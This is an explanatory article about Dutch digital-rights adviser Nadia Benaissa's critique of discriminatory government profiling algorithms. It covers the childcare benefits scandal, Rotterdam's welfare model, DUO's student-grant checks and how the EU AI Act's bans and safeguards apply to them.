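# Nadia Benaissa on government algorithms, discrimination and the EU AI Act

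## Who is Nadia Benaissa, and what happened in the childcare benefits scandal?

Nadia Benaissa is a policy adviser at Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights organisation in Amsterdam, where she works on algorithms, artificial intelligence and privacy. She focuses mainly on how government bodies such as tax offices, municipalities and police forces use software to pick out people who might be breaking a rule. She argues that public bodies choose to use discriminatory algorithms and should answer for that choice. Much of the Dutch debate on this question began with the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits.

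The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek* (2022), the edited transcript of a Dutch senate committee hearing on 4 February 2022, records Benaissa calling herself a "juriste van huis uit" (a jurist by training). The committee wanted to know why discrimination persists in practice when the law forbids it, and it had invited her to talk about algorithms in police work. At one point the chair asked her to say more about how the systems work and less about what Bits of Freedom thinks of them. She is an advocate, and her statements should be read with that in mind.

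Earlier she worked as a municipal data protection officer, according to the podcast Future Based, which interviewed her. European privacy law requires every municipality to appoint such an officer, who checks from the inside whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully. She also signed *De staat van privacy bij gemeenten* (Benaissa, 2022), a study of privacy compliance in the ten largest Dutch municipalities, which together hold data on about 3.8 million people. The afterword discloses that the adviser involved had once been data protection officer at one of the ten, which it does not name, and that the findings rest only on documents the municipalities supplied. Several municipalities had no complete record of what personal data they held or why, but were keen on data-driven work. Benaissa advised them not to start with big data or algorithms until their basic records were in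 order.

She also wrote an essay on the right to privacy in Giannopoulou, Mazgal and colleagues' *Digital Rights are Charter Rights*, a collection on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. She and her colleague Alice Dallinga wrote the article *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* ("The government must stop using profiling algorithms", 2026).

Bits of Freedom, a foundation with a small permanent staff and hundreds of volunteers, says it was founded in 1999. It is funded by individual donors, corporate supporters, funds and project subsidies, and takes no money from governments or Big Tech. It does research, campaigns, lobbies and takes legal action in The Hague and in Brussels, where it pressed for changes to the EU's AI Act. It argues in its *Data justice* programme that the state should always be able to demonstrate that its algorithms do not discriminate.

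### Profiling, scores and discrimination

*Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines an algorithm as a series of steps that a computer can carry out automatically. Most of the algorithms in this story do profiling, which means they use data about people's characteristics to estimate how they will behave. For example, a benefits office is profiling if it treats a low income as a sign that a parent will make mistakes on the form. The office usually gets a risk score, which can be a number or a category, and uses it to decide whom to check. If it receives 100,000 applications and has staff to examine 2,000, it can pick the 2,000 with the highest scores.

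In a rule-based system, people write the selection rules themselves, such as a rule to check every parent who claims more hours of childcare than they work. A self-learning algorithm derives its rules from past cases. Developers feed it old benefit files, some correct and some faulty, and it identifies which characteristics were associated with the faulty ones.

The old files are the weak spot because officials may have checked some groups more than others. In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 parents both make mistakes in 5% of applications. Officials have checked 2,000 files from the first group and only 200 from the second, so they have found about 100 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A system that counts every unchecked file as correct will put the first group's risk at 1% and the second's at 0.1%, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from where officials looked.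 Training the system only on checked files would avoid this error, provided officials had picked those files at random within each group. Benaissa described the same mechanism to the Eerste Kamer, using police data as her example. When officers concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, they produce figures that lead them back there, and "you are actually predicting the past in the future" (translated).

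Discrimination in such a system can be direct or indirect. It is direct when an office treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race, for instance by checking a mother's claim because her family is Moroccan. It is indirect when the office uses a seemingly neutral criterion that disadvantages people with such a trait without sufficient justification, for instance by checking everyone in a postcode area where many migrant families live. Benaissa told the senators that deleting ethnicity and nationality from the data does not rule out discrimination, because postcode or income can stand in for them.

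### From a form to a debt

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 and left enforcement to the tax authority. Parents receive the money in advance, and the authority calculates the final amount after the year ends, when it knows their income. Blokker (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* that the entitlement changes with income, so some correction afterwards is normal.

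The politics of fraud changed around 2011 to 2013, when the press reported that organised groups had obtained Dutch benefits for people who lived abroad, some of them Bulgarian families. The University of Antwerp puts the loss in this "Bulgarian fraud" at about €10 million. The government responded by speeding up recovery and treating errors above a certain threshold as possible fraud. The tax authority also had a financial motive. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known study of the algorithm's role, it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself out of the money it seized. Amnesty called this a perverse incentive, since the authority gained from a seizure whether or not the accusation was right.

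In 2013 the authority began to use what it called the risk classification model, which scored each application for childcare benefit on the risk that it was inaccurate. One of the model's inputs was a field reading "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch received higher scores. Low income and dual nationality were also indicators, according to Heikkilä (2022) in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a Politico article that draws on reporting by the newspaper *Trouw*. Blokker also lists the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre as an indicator.

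Heikkilä wrote that the tax authority developed the criteria itself, while Amnesty and the University of Antwerp describe a self-learning algorithm. Both accounts can be true if officials chose the input characteristics and the algorithm then calculated the weight of each.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), the national privacy regulator, tested the model with pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except that one was Dutch and the other was not. According to the University of Antwerp, the model rated the non-Dutch applicant as the higher risk. This is strong evidence because it rules out the defence that foreign applicants shared some other risky characteristic.

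When a parent received a high score, the authority suspended their benefit, opened an investigation and asked for more proof of entitlement. Accounts differ on how much human judgement was involved. The University of Antwerp writes that the authority stopped payments without any later assessment by an official, although it also describes the scores as a way of selecting parents for audits by officials. Amnesty International describes a civil servant who handled the case but could not see why the score was high. Amnesty's version is more plausible. It is also worse in some ways, because an official who knows only that a file is suspicious has little to test the suspicion against. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

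The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist. In 2020, *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the authority had secretly used it for two decades to record "signals" of possible fraud, some credible and some baseless. People on the list could not find out why they were there or defend themselves. An audit found that officials had paid particular attention to people with "a non-Western appearance" and to Turkish and Moroccan nationals. Heikkilä reported that being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the benefits model.

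The debts were so large because the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year when it found an irregularity. For example, a parent who had received €15,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own compulsory contribution would owe the full €15,000, whereas a proportionate correction would have been in the hundreds of euros. If she made the same mistake for several years, she would owe the benefits for all of them. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect. The University of Antwerp puts the average claim at €27,500 to €30,000, which parents had to pay at once and in full. The authority read the law on income-related benefits as forbidding it to weigh proportionality, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading several times.

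Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, got a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay the childcare allowance she had received since 2008. The bill came to more than €100,000, and she told Heikkilä that the affair took nine years of her life. Other families lost their homes or their marriages. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into foster care, and some victims killed themselves.

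Estimates of the number of victims vary by source and date. A widely circulated figure is 26,000, but it counts families, so it is lower than a count of parents would be. The University of Antwerp gives an estimate of 35,000 parents, and Blokker, writing in 2026, still cites "more than 35.000", a number he takes from research published in 2021. That figure is the best documented, but it is better read as a minimum because parents kept applying for compensation after 2021, and each one the government recognises adds to the total.

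The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal. Rutte returned with a new government within the year. The state promised victims €30,000 each, roughly what the average parent had been told to repay. Amnesty International objected that a flat sum did not reflect individual cases or compensate victims for the discrimination itself.

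In December 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data on applicants' dual nationality. Benaissa noted in her municipal study that the authority should have deleted those data in 2014, and she used the case to show how badly kept records make worse problems possible. In April 2022, the regulator fined the authority another €3.7 million over the blacklist, because the authority had no legal basis for it and had kept the information too long. Aleid Wolfsen, who headed the regulator, said that officials had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for over six years, and that some of them could not get a payment plan or debt restructuring as a result.

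### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

Popular accounts often focus on the software. Krott (2023), in *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, wrote that a discriminatory algorithm was central to the affair. In *AI regulation*, an interview with CIVICUS, Benaissa briefly describes profiling, followed by false accusations, suspended benefits and financial ruin, but doesn't mention the recovery law. Blokker makes a larger error by attributing the scandal to SyRI, a separate system for linking government databases, which a court in The Hague ruled against in February 2020.

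Amnesty was more careful, even though its report is about the algorithm. It said the causes included harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, ruthless recovery of payments, obstruction and ignored warnings, and it explicitly did not attribute all the harm to the discrimination it described. In a later briefing, Amnesty International (2023) wrote that the algorithm had "partly led" (translated) to the scandal.

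The cautious version fits the facts better. The model affected whom officials checked, and the law determined how much parents had to repay after a mistake. If the recovery rule had been proportionate, the authority would still have discriminated, but most of the parents it picked out would have faced an unpleasant letter and a modest bill. If officials had instead picked parents at random under the same law, thousands of families would still have been ruined financially, though fewer of them would have been migrants. Leysner's case also supports this version, because the model can't have brought her to the authority's attention. Her letter came in 2012, a year before the model existed.

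Officials also discriminated without using software. According to the University of Antwerp's account of the regulator's findings, the benefits office decided to investigate all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country after about a hundred of them came under suspicion in connection with one childcare agency. That decision may well have influenced the model too, since a system that learns from past investigations will pick up the preferences of the people who ordered them.

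The algorithm mattered because it applied a prejudice routinely to every application and hid that prejudice from the parents and even from the staff who acted on it. Without the nationality field, many of the people who ended up in the recovery process might never have entered it. It is hard to say how many without knowing how many parents came in through the model, how many through the blacklist and how many through investigations of whole childcare agencies.

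The parliamentary inquiries spread the blame widely. The 2020 committee found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. According to the University of Antwerp's summary of the committee's report, algorithms played "a certain part". A second inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, reported in 2024 under the title *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). The Dutch interior ministry's list of repairs, in a letter to parliament about Amnesty's study, covered the harshness of official decisions, citizens' access to justice, the prevention of discrimination, and the use of data and IT (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). Three years later, Bits of Freedom (2025) wrote that the tax authority was still breaking privacy law and that citizens were again suffering the consequences.

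## Why does she hold people responsible for what algorithms do?

After the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch politicians agreed that many mistakes had happened within "the system". Bits of Freedom objected to this wording in an unsigned article, *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021), published by the European digital-rights network EDRi. The system "doesn't operate of its own accord", Bits of Freedom wrote, because people program it and their political decisions end up in it. The tax authority's algorithm was self-learning, but someone had decided to use dual nationality as an indicator. Bits of Freedom wanted accountability for such decisions. Parents who had asked to see their files had received pages of blacked-out text.

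Benaissa was milder when she spoke to the broadcaster NOS that year. NOS and regional broadcasters had found at least 25 municipalities that profiled their residents, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*. Nissewaard and Goirle used risk profiles to decide which welfare files to examine, while Twenterand looked for debts and "care problems". Benaissa said it was difficult to rule out discrimination completely. She believed that municipalities meant well, "but as a citizen you are quickly put in a corner" (translated). So she holds public bodies responsible even when she thinks they mean well.

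She was harsher in a paper she signed for Bits of Freedom on 22 June 2023, written at the AP's request. She wrote that it was not unusual for organisations to know that their processes discriminated. The tax authority had decided to add nationality to its algorithm, and the foreign ministry had ignored its own data protection officer's criticism of an algorithm for visa applications. She concluded that using a discriminatory algorithm was in some cases "a conscious choice" (translated). For her, that includes accepting a risk of discrimination as well as deciding to discriminate. Accepting a risk is much easier to prove, because it is enough to show that the organisation had a warning on file and decided to carry on.

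In her account, other organisations go wrong because they treat figures as objective and neutral. Her examples are statistics on women's position in the labour market, which partly reflect discrimination against pregnant women, and crime figures in which migrants are overrepresented, which partly reflect ethnic profiling by the police. When an office feeds such figures into a system without that context, the old unequal treatment becomes part of its routine, where it is harder to see.

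These are different problems, though Benaissa treats them together. The labour statistics may be accurate, because employers did treat those women worse, while the crime figures may be wrong because they leave out offences in places where the police weren't looking. Better counting could fix only the crime figures.

She also wanted stricter supervision of public bodies because, she wrote, they give themselves a lot of freedom to experiment, and risky behaviour benefits them while citizens bear the damage. She rejects the excuse that an automated decision is too complicated to explain. In her view, an office that can't explain decisions made with a technology shouldn't use that technology.

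### How old checks distort new ones

Another invented example shows how the skew from uneven checks can sustain itself. Two groups of 10,000 households each make errors in 5% of their benefit claims. An office checks 2,000 households in group A and 500 in group B, and finds 100 errors in A and 25 in B. By that count, group A looks four times as risky. If the office divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again check 2,000 and 500 households, and again find about 100 and 25 errors. It could repeat this split for decades, even though both groups make errors at the same rate.

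The office found 5 errors per 100 checks in both groups, so dividing errors by checks would expose the mistake. The result is biased only if the office counts unchecked households as error-free.

Leaving out the unchecked households isn't enough, though, if officials didn't choose at random which ones to check. Suppose the true error rate is still 5% in both groups, but the 500 households checked in group B came from tip-offs, and one tip in five was right. The office would find 100 errors in 500 checks, a rate of 20%, and group B would look four times as risky as group A.

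### Rotterdam's welfare model

Something like this may have happened in Rotterdam, one of the cases in Benaissa's paper. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a self-learning algorithm, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and describes its analysis in *Methodology*. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the trees before it, and combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

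The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. With the same method, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in it as a single Dutch man. As in the AP's test of the childcare model, other differences between the groups can't explain these results.

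The language result matters because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. Language is an imperfect proxy for origin, though, and Turkish speakers were underrepresented in the high-risk group.

Lighthouse Reports itself described the experiment's limits. The city did not release the labels showing who had broken a rule, so the journalists couldn't check whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. They also ran their tests on the training data, which was unrepresentative. About half the people in it had a record of some violation, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks. The city had found many of them through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups. Age was the most important input, yet the data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would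 have had about 880.

The model wasn't very accurate either. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find 21 violations per 100 people, the model would find about 32, so roughly two out of three people it selected would go through an investigation that found no violation. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is small for such intrusive checks.

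Rotterdam largely conceded the point. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had shown similar bias, that it had changed the variables four times, and that it had stopped using the model in 2021. It also said it now considered the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. According to WIRED, external auditors had also criticised the system because citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The unequal treatment was measured and the city admits it, which is strong evidence of discrimination but not the same as a court's finding.

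Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age or district too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. This fits Benaissa's argument that people are responsible for what algorithms do.

### The student grant checks

The clearest official findings concern DUO, the Dutch education agency. The case isn't in her paper because it was only just becoming news. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch students who only pretended to have moved out, it gave everyone a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. An official then went down the list and chose whom to check.

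In 2023 lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had assisted in these cases had a migration background. DUO commissioned the foundation Algorithm Audit to investigate, and Statistics Netherlands supplied group-level data on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) shows that in 2014 the profile put students with a non-European migration background in the high-risk category twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Officials then widened the gap, as they were 5.5 times as likely to select a student with a non-European background within that category. Such students were also three times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

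The profile had no field for origin, but education and distance from parents acted as proxies for it. Of the students on the lowest vocational courses who lived within a kilometre of their parents, 57.5% had a non-European background, compared with 9.5% of university students who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Age slightly offset this effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave younger students higher scores.

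In March 2024, the education minister accepted that DUO had indirectly discriminated and apologised, according to a later letter to parliament (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2024)). The government maintained that the investigations did not show direct discrimination. Computable reported that the AP had also found indirect discrimination and had concluded that the algorithm was unlawful because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria. A court in Overijssel threw out the evidence in one student's case. The government then set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students whom DUO had checked and fined between 2012 and 2023, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*.

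The discrimination is well established, but "conscious choice" describes it poorly. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had failed to evaluate how its algorithm worked, which looks more like carelessness. Benaissa could fairly reply that running an unevaluated system on hundreds of thousands of students is also a choice, but accusing DUO of that is different from accusing it of knowingly discriminating.

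A defender of the profile could also use the figures to argue that officials were visiting the right students. In 2014 officials visited 2,810 students and found misuse by 1,240 of them. Combining those totals with Algorithm Audit's breakdown by origin shows that officials found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019 the rates were about 51% and 32%.

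Algorithm Audit declined to draw that conclusion. Officials had not chosen students at random within either group, so the visits can't show how common misuse was among the students they didn't visit. DUO's random sample was too small to settle the question, and the researchers couldn't examine whether the visits were biased, so nobody knows whether the groups differed in how often they broke the rules.

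### Visas, SyRI and the Top400

The evidence is weaker for the other cases Benaissa cites. The foreign ministry had profiled millions of short-stay visa applicants by nationality, gender and age since 2015, according to DutchNews.nl's *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023), a summary of an investigation by the newspaper *NRC* and Lighthouse Reports. The system automatically put high-risk applicants on an "intensive track", which could mean long delays and refusal. The ministry defended the system as efficient and was still using it in April 2023, although its own privacy chief had recommended dropping it.

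If that reporting is right, the ministry knowingly accepted a risk, as Benaissa says. But she also wrote that the algorithm made racist decisions, which goes further than the evidence. The journalists described a "potentially illegal" system that affected how closely officials examined an application, and DutchNews.nl mentioned no ruling against it. The use of nationality is also harder to judge here than in childcare benefits, because visa law treats people differently by nationality.

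In 2020 a court banned SyRI, a system for linking government databases, partly because it was not transparent enough and carried a risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. That risk is not proof that officials had discriminated against particular people. Benaissa uses the case mainly to complain that municipalities kept using comparable fraud algorithms after the ban. Anton Ekker, the lawyer who won the case, doubted whether municipalities had enough expertise, since they often depended heavily on outside IT suppliers. In Benaissa's view, buying a system from a supplier wouldn't excuse them.

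Her paper also lists Amsterdam's Top400, which she wrote put children and their families under extreme surveillance. The paper gives no evidence that a discriminatory algorithm selected them. Damien Sardjoe was 14 when police put him on the related Top600, a list of people thought to be at risk of committing serious crimes, according to The Star's *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears*. He then faced a mix of care and punishment, and his life began to fall apart. His story is a good reason to worry about putting children on such lists, but it can't establish discrimination.

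### Can measurement remove the discrimination?

Perhaps public bodies could keep their algorithms and test them properly. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined this for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and interviewed 14 data professionals, mostly about work in public bodies. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), she says measurement can reveal unequal treatment but can't replace a court's judgement about whether that treatment is justified.

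An auditor can easily compare how often a system selects people from each group if there are data on who belongs to which group. Often there are none, because privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Comparing false alarms is harder. The auditor needs to know how many innocent people the system flagged and how many it left alone, but an office only knows the truth about people it has checked. Checking a random sample would solve this, but Weerts's interviewees said that random checks can be hard to defend inside an organisation, because inspectors feel they are wasting their time on files that are almost certainly fine.

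Deleting inputs only partly prevents discrimination. Weerts writes that leaving out protected traits is generally enough to prevent direct discrimination, and it would have removed gender from Rotterdam's model. But indirect discrimination can remain, as Benaissa told the senators. Removing the obvious substitutes for those traits doesn't solve the problem either, because if violations in the training data are associated with migration background, an accurate self-learning algorithm will reproduce that association through combinations of other inputs.

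Computer scientists have also proposed hundreds of "debiasing" methods, such as setting a different risk threshold for each group. Weerts expects most of them to fail, because they equalise a number regardless of why it differed. An office could equalise its error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to treat better. None of the 14 professionals used these methods. Weerts prefers to look for the cause, which may mean collecting better data or giving clearer information to people who keep making the same mistake on a form.

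The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society, had told parliament in November 2022 that agencies could not guarantee zero discrimination from self-learning algorithms. One difficulty, according to its *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes*, is that measures of fairness can contradict each other. In another invented case, 1,000 of 10,000 households in group A have made an error, as have 500 of 10,000 in group B. A perfect system flags those 1,500 households and accuses nobody falsely, but it flags group A twice as often. To flag 750 households in each group, the office would have to ignore 250 errors in A and investigate 250 blameless households in B.

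Choosing between those outcomes is a political decision. The Rathenau Instituut added that a politician who wants a guarantee must give up self-learning algorithms, for instance by returning to random checks. Such checks might catch fewer offenders or require more staff, although it is often unclear how much better profiling works. Several of Weerts's interviewees said that developers shouldn't have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, but had the impression that organisations sometimes left the decision to them anyway. This supports Benaissa's view of responsibility better than most of her own examples do, because a manager who leaves the decision to a programmer has still made a choice.

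### Would officials choose more fairly?

An office that drops its algorithm still has to decide whom to check, and officials have prejudices. At DUO, manual selection by officials added more bias than the profile did and was harder to audit. Algorithm Audit traced the profile's bias to education and distance, but its study did not cover how the bias in manual selection arose. It found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggested that work instructions might be the cause, such as a rule that exempted student houses from home visits. Nobody can rerun an official's past decisions with only the student's origin changed, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model.

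This is a good argument, but it depends on auditors being able to see the algorithm. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it that level of access. The decisions of DUO's officials also don't show what people would do without software, because the officials worked from a list sorted by risk score.

The argument weakens the hope that switching off an algorithm will end discrimination more than it weakens Benaissa's claim about responsibility. Benefits officials didn't need a risk score to decide to investigate every parent of Ghanaian origin. DUO was responsible for its work instructions as well as its scoring criteria, and it could have tested both.

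## What did Bits of Freedom ask of the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

The EU's AI Act will oblige many public bodies to do the kind of testing that DUO neglected. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It divides AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

Article 5 prohibits the unacceptable uses. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider (the organisation that develops it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) have duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists many high-risk uses, in areas including jobs, education, policing and public benefits. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry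 almost no new duties.

### Three bans "without ifs or buts"

Seven months after the AI Act proposal, Bits of Freedom (2021) asked the Dutch parliament to press for three bans "without ifs or buts" (translated). The request, in an unsigned *Position paper ten behoeve van het rondetafelgesprek Maatschappelijk middenveld, bedrijfsleven en brancheorganisaties*, covered systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age or disability, social scoring based on people's tracked behaviour, and biometric surveillance in public space, such as recognising passers-by by their faces. Article 5 includes all three bans, but with many conditions and exceptions.

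The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities came closest to what Bits of Freedom asked for. Lawmakers extended it to people in a specific social or economic situation, such as poverty. But the ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

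Article 5 bans social scoring when a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. For example, a city couldn't refuse someone a childcare place because an AI system had marked them down for unpaid library fines. But the Commission does not regard fraud detection as prohibited if it has a clearly defined purpose and complies with EU and national law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Much of the profiling that worries Bits of Freedom could therefore continue.

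Bits of Freedom lost most on biometric surveillance. Its *schriftelijke inbreng kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022), an unsigned letter to a Dutch parliamentary committee, objected that the draft banned only real-time identification, and only for law enforcement. Police could still run face recognition on old footage, which would turn every ordinary camera into a potential face-recognition camera. Companies could also use the technology.

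For a while it seemed Bits of Freedom might win this argument. In May 2023 the European Parliament's lead committees voted to ban all real-time and most retrospective identification in public spaces, according to EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023). Parliament gave up most of this in negotiations with the member states. The final ban still covers only real-time identification for law enforcement, and police may use it to find missing people, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects of certain serious crimes. Retrospective identification is classed as high-risk, so police may use it under conditions. The ban does not cover companies, although data protection law restricts them.

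### What can affected people find out and do?

The 2022 letter also complained that the draft gave affected people no way to obtain an explanation, complain, or have a decision reviewed and corrected. The draft required only that the deployer, which it called the "user", could interpret a system's output. Citizens would at most be told that they were dealing with AI, and that requirement had broad exceptions.

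Bits of Freedom argued that data protection law couldn't fill this gap, because it applies only to personal data and an office can build a profile without any. Suppose an office finds in anonymous statistics that low-income families with three children make more mistakes on their forms. Data protection law starts to apply when the office matches that profile to a particular mother, after it has already made the choices that put her under suspicion.

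Bits of Freedom concluded that if meaningful transparency was impossible, organisations should not use AI in decisions that affect people's lives. Benaissa repeated that rule under her own name in her 2023 paper for the AP. The final Act doesn't include this rule. An office that cannot explain a decision may then be in breach of the Act, but no provision stops it from adopting a system it cannot explain.

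Lawmakers did add several safeguards that the 2021 draft lacked. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can search. Article 27 also requires them to assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

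Civil society groups were still disappointed. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis, lists Benaissa among its eleven contributors. The coalition counted public registration and impact assessments as successes, but objected that police and migration authorities register only limited information, in a part of the database that the public can't see. It also objected that deployers must list the risks to people without having to decide whether those risks are acceptable. Lawmakers had dropped a duty to consult affected people, and the coalition thought the right to complain "lacks teeth".

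Two of its criticisms seem overstated. It wrote that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints, but Article 85 lets any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement do so, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes. That would include a foundation like Bits of Freedom, although the Act gives it no special right to represent victims. The coalition also objected that providers could decide for themselves that a system on the Annex III list was not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for some systems, but never for those that profile people.

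### The ban on predicting crime, phrase by phrase

Article 5(1)(d) matters most for government profiling. It bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that human assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

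The AP asked for views on this ban in 2025. *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2025), a joint submission with no named author, argued for interpreting the ban broadly. The Commission had published guidelines on the bans two months earlier, but these are not binding, so the courts ultimately decide how to interpret the bans.

**"An AI system."** The submission warned that it was unclear whether the Act covers rule-based systems such as DUO's. The Act's preamble says the definition of AI should not include systems that only execute rules defined by people. A simple points table like DUO's probably falls outside that definition, even if it discriminates. More elaborate rule-based software can still count as AI, since the EU's list of AI technologies includes expert systems.

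Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told Context in 2023 that an overly detailed definition could lead organisations to switch methods just to escape the Act. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom answered this problem by arguing that the AP should take any discriminatory system offline, because discrimination is illegal whatever the technology.

The ban concerns predictions that an individual will commit "a criminal offence". It doesn't cover forecasts about neighbourhoods or, on its wording, predictions that someone will break a purely administrative rule. The submission argued that systems used in administrative law could still fall under the ban. It cited an example of a prohibited system from the Commission's guidelines, a tool for detecting tax fraud that resembles the Dutch childcare model. The example is good evidence for this reading when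 an office is looking for fraud, which is a crime, but weaker evidence when it is looking for honest mistakes.

Amnesty and Bits of Freedom feared that the word "solely" in the ban would let an agency escape it by having an official rubber-stamp the scores. They relied on the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on a German credit agency's scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the later decision depends heavily on it. The two organisations wanted the AP to apply the same logic to the ban, so that it would cover cases where an official mainly follows the score.

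The comparison isn't exact, because "solely" describes how an organisation reaches a decision in data protection law, where a human's contribution can matter a lot, but describes what the risk assessment is based on in Article 5(1)(d). The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the guidelines in the same way, saying the ban applies only if the assessment rests solely on profiling, personality traits or both. An official who approves a score without looking into it adds nothing to that basis, so the ban should apply even without SCHUFA. An agency would have a better chance of escaping the ban if it added other evidence, such as a witness statement.

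The guidelines also show that a prohibited profile can consist of ordinary data. The law firm Wiggin cites the guidelines' example of a law enforcement agency that predicts criminal behaviour from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

The submission wanted **"objective and verifiable facts"** to mean facts that amount to a concrete, individual and reasonable suspicion of guilt. It wanted to exclude vague "signals" and police records about people who were never suspects, such as peaceful demonstrators. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because the human assessment must "already" rest on the facts, so an agency cannot use a risk score to create the suspicion that justifies the score. Lawmakers also referred to reasonable suspicion in the preamble, but not in the article itself.

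The Commission is more permissive about people with a criminal record. Its guidelines leave several tools for predicting reoffending outside the ban, including some that judges use when deciding on pre-trial detention. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom replied that such tools carry a high risk of discrimination, because criminal records partly reflect whom the police chose to stop and prosecute.

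### A childcare benefits model under the Act

Suppose a tax authority used a model like the Dutch one today, with citizenship still among its inputs. Because the model is self-learning, it is clearly an AI system.

The authority could argue that the ban on crime prediction doesn't apply, because the model estimates whether an application is inaccurate and most inaccurate applications aren't crimes. That defence would be weak if the authority treated errors as possible fraud, as the Dutch one did. The ban on social scoring would probably be harder for the authority to avoid. According to Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom, the Commission considers its tax fraud example a breach of both bans. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* also reports that welfare agencies may not use AI for social scoring with unrelated personal data such as origin and race. The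 exception for lawful fraud detection wouldn't cover a model like the Dutch one, since the AP found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully.

So the original model would probably be illegal today. The bans would probably no longer apply if the authority removed citizenship from the model, kept only data relevant to the benefit, such as income, working hours and childcare costs, and checked each file properly before suspending a payment. The model could still discriminate indirectly.

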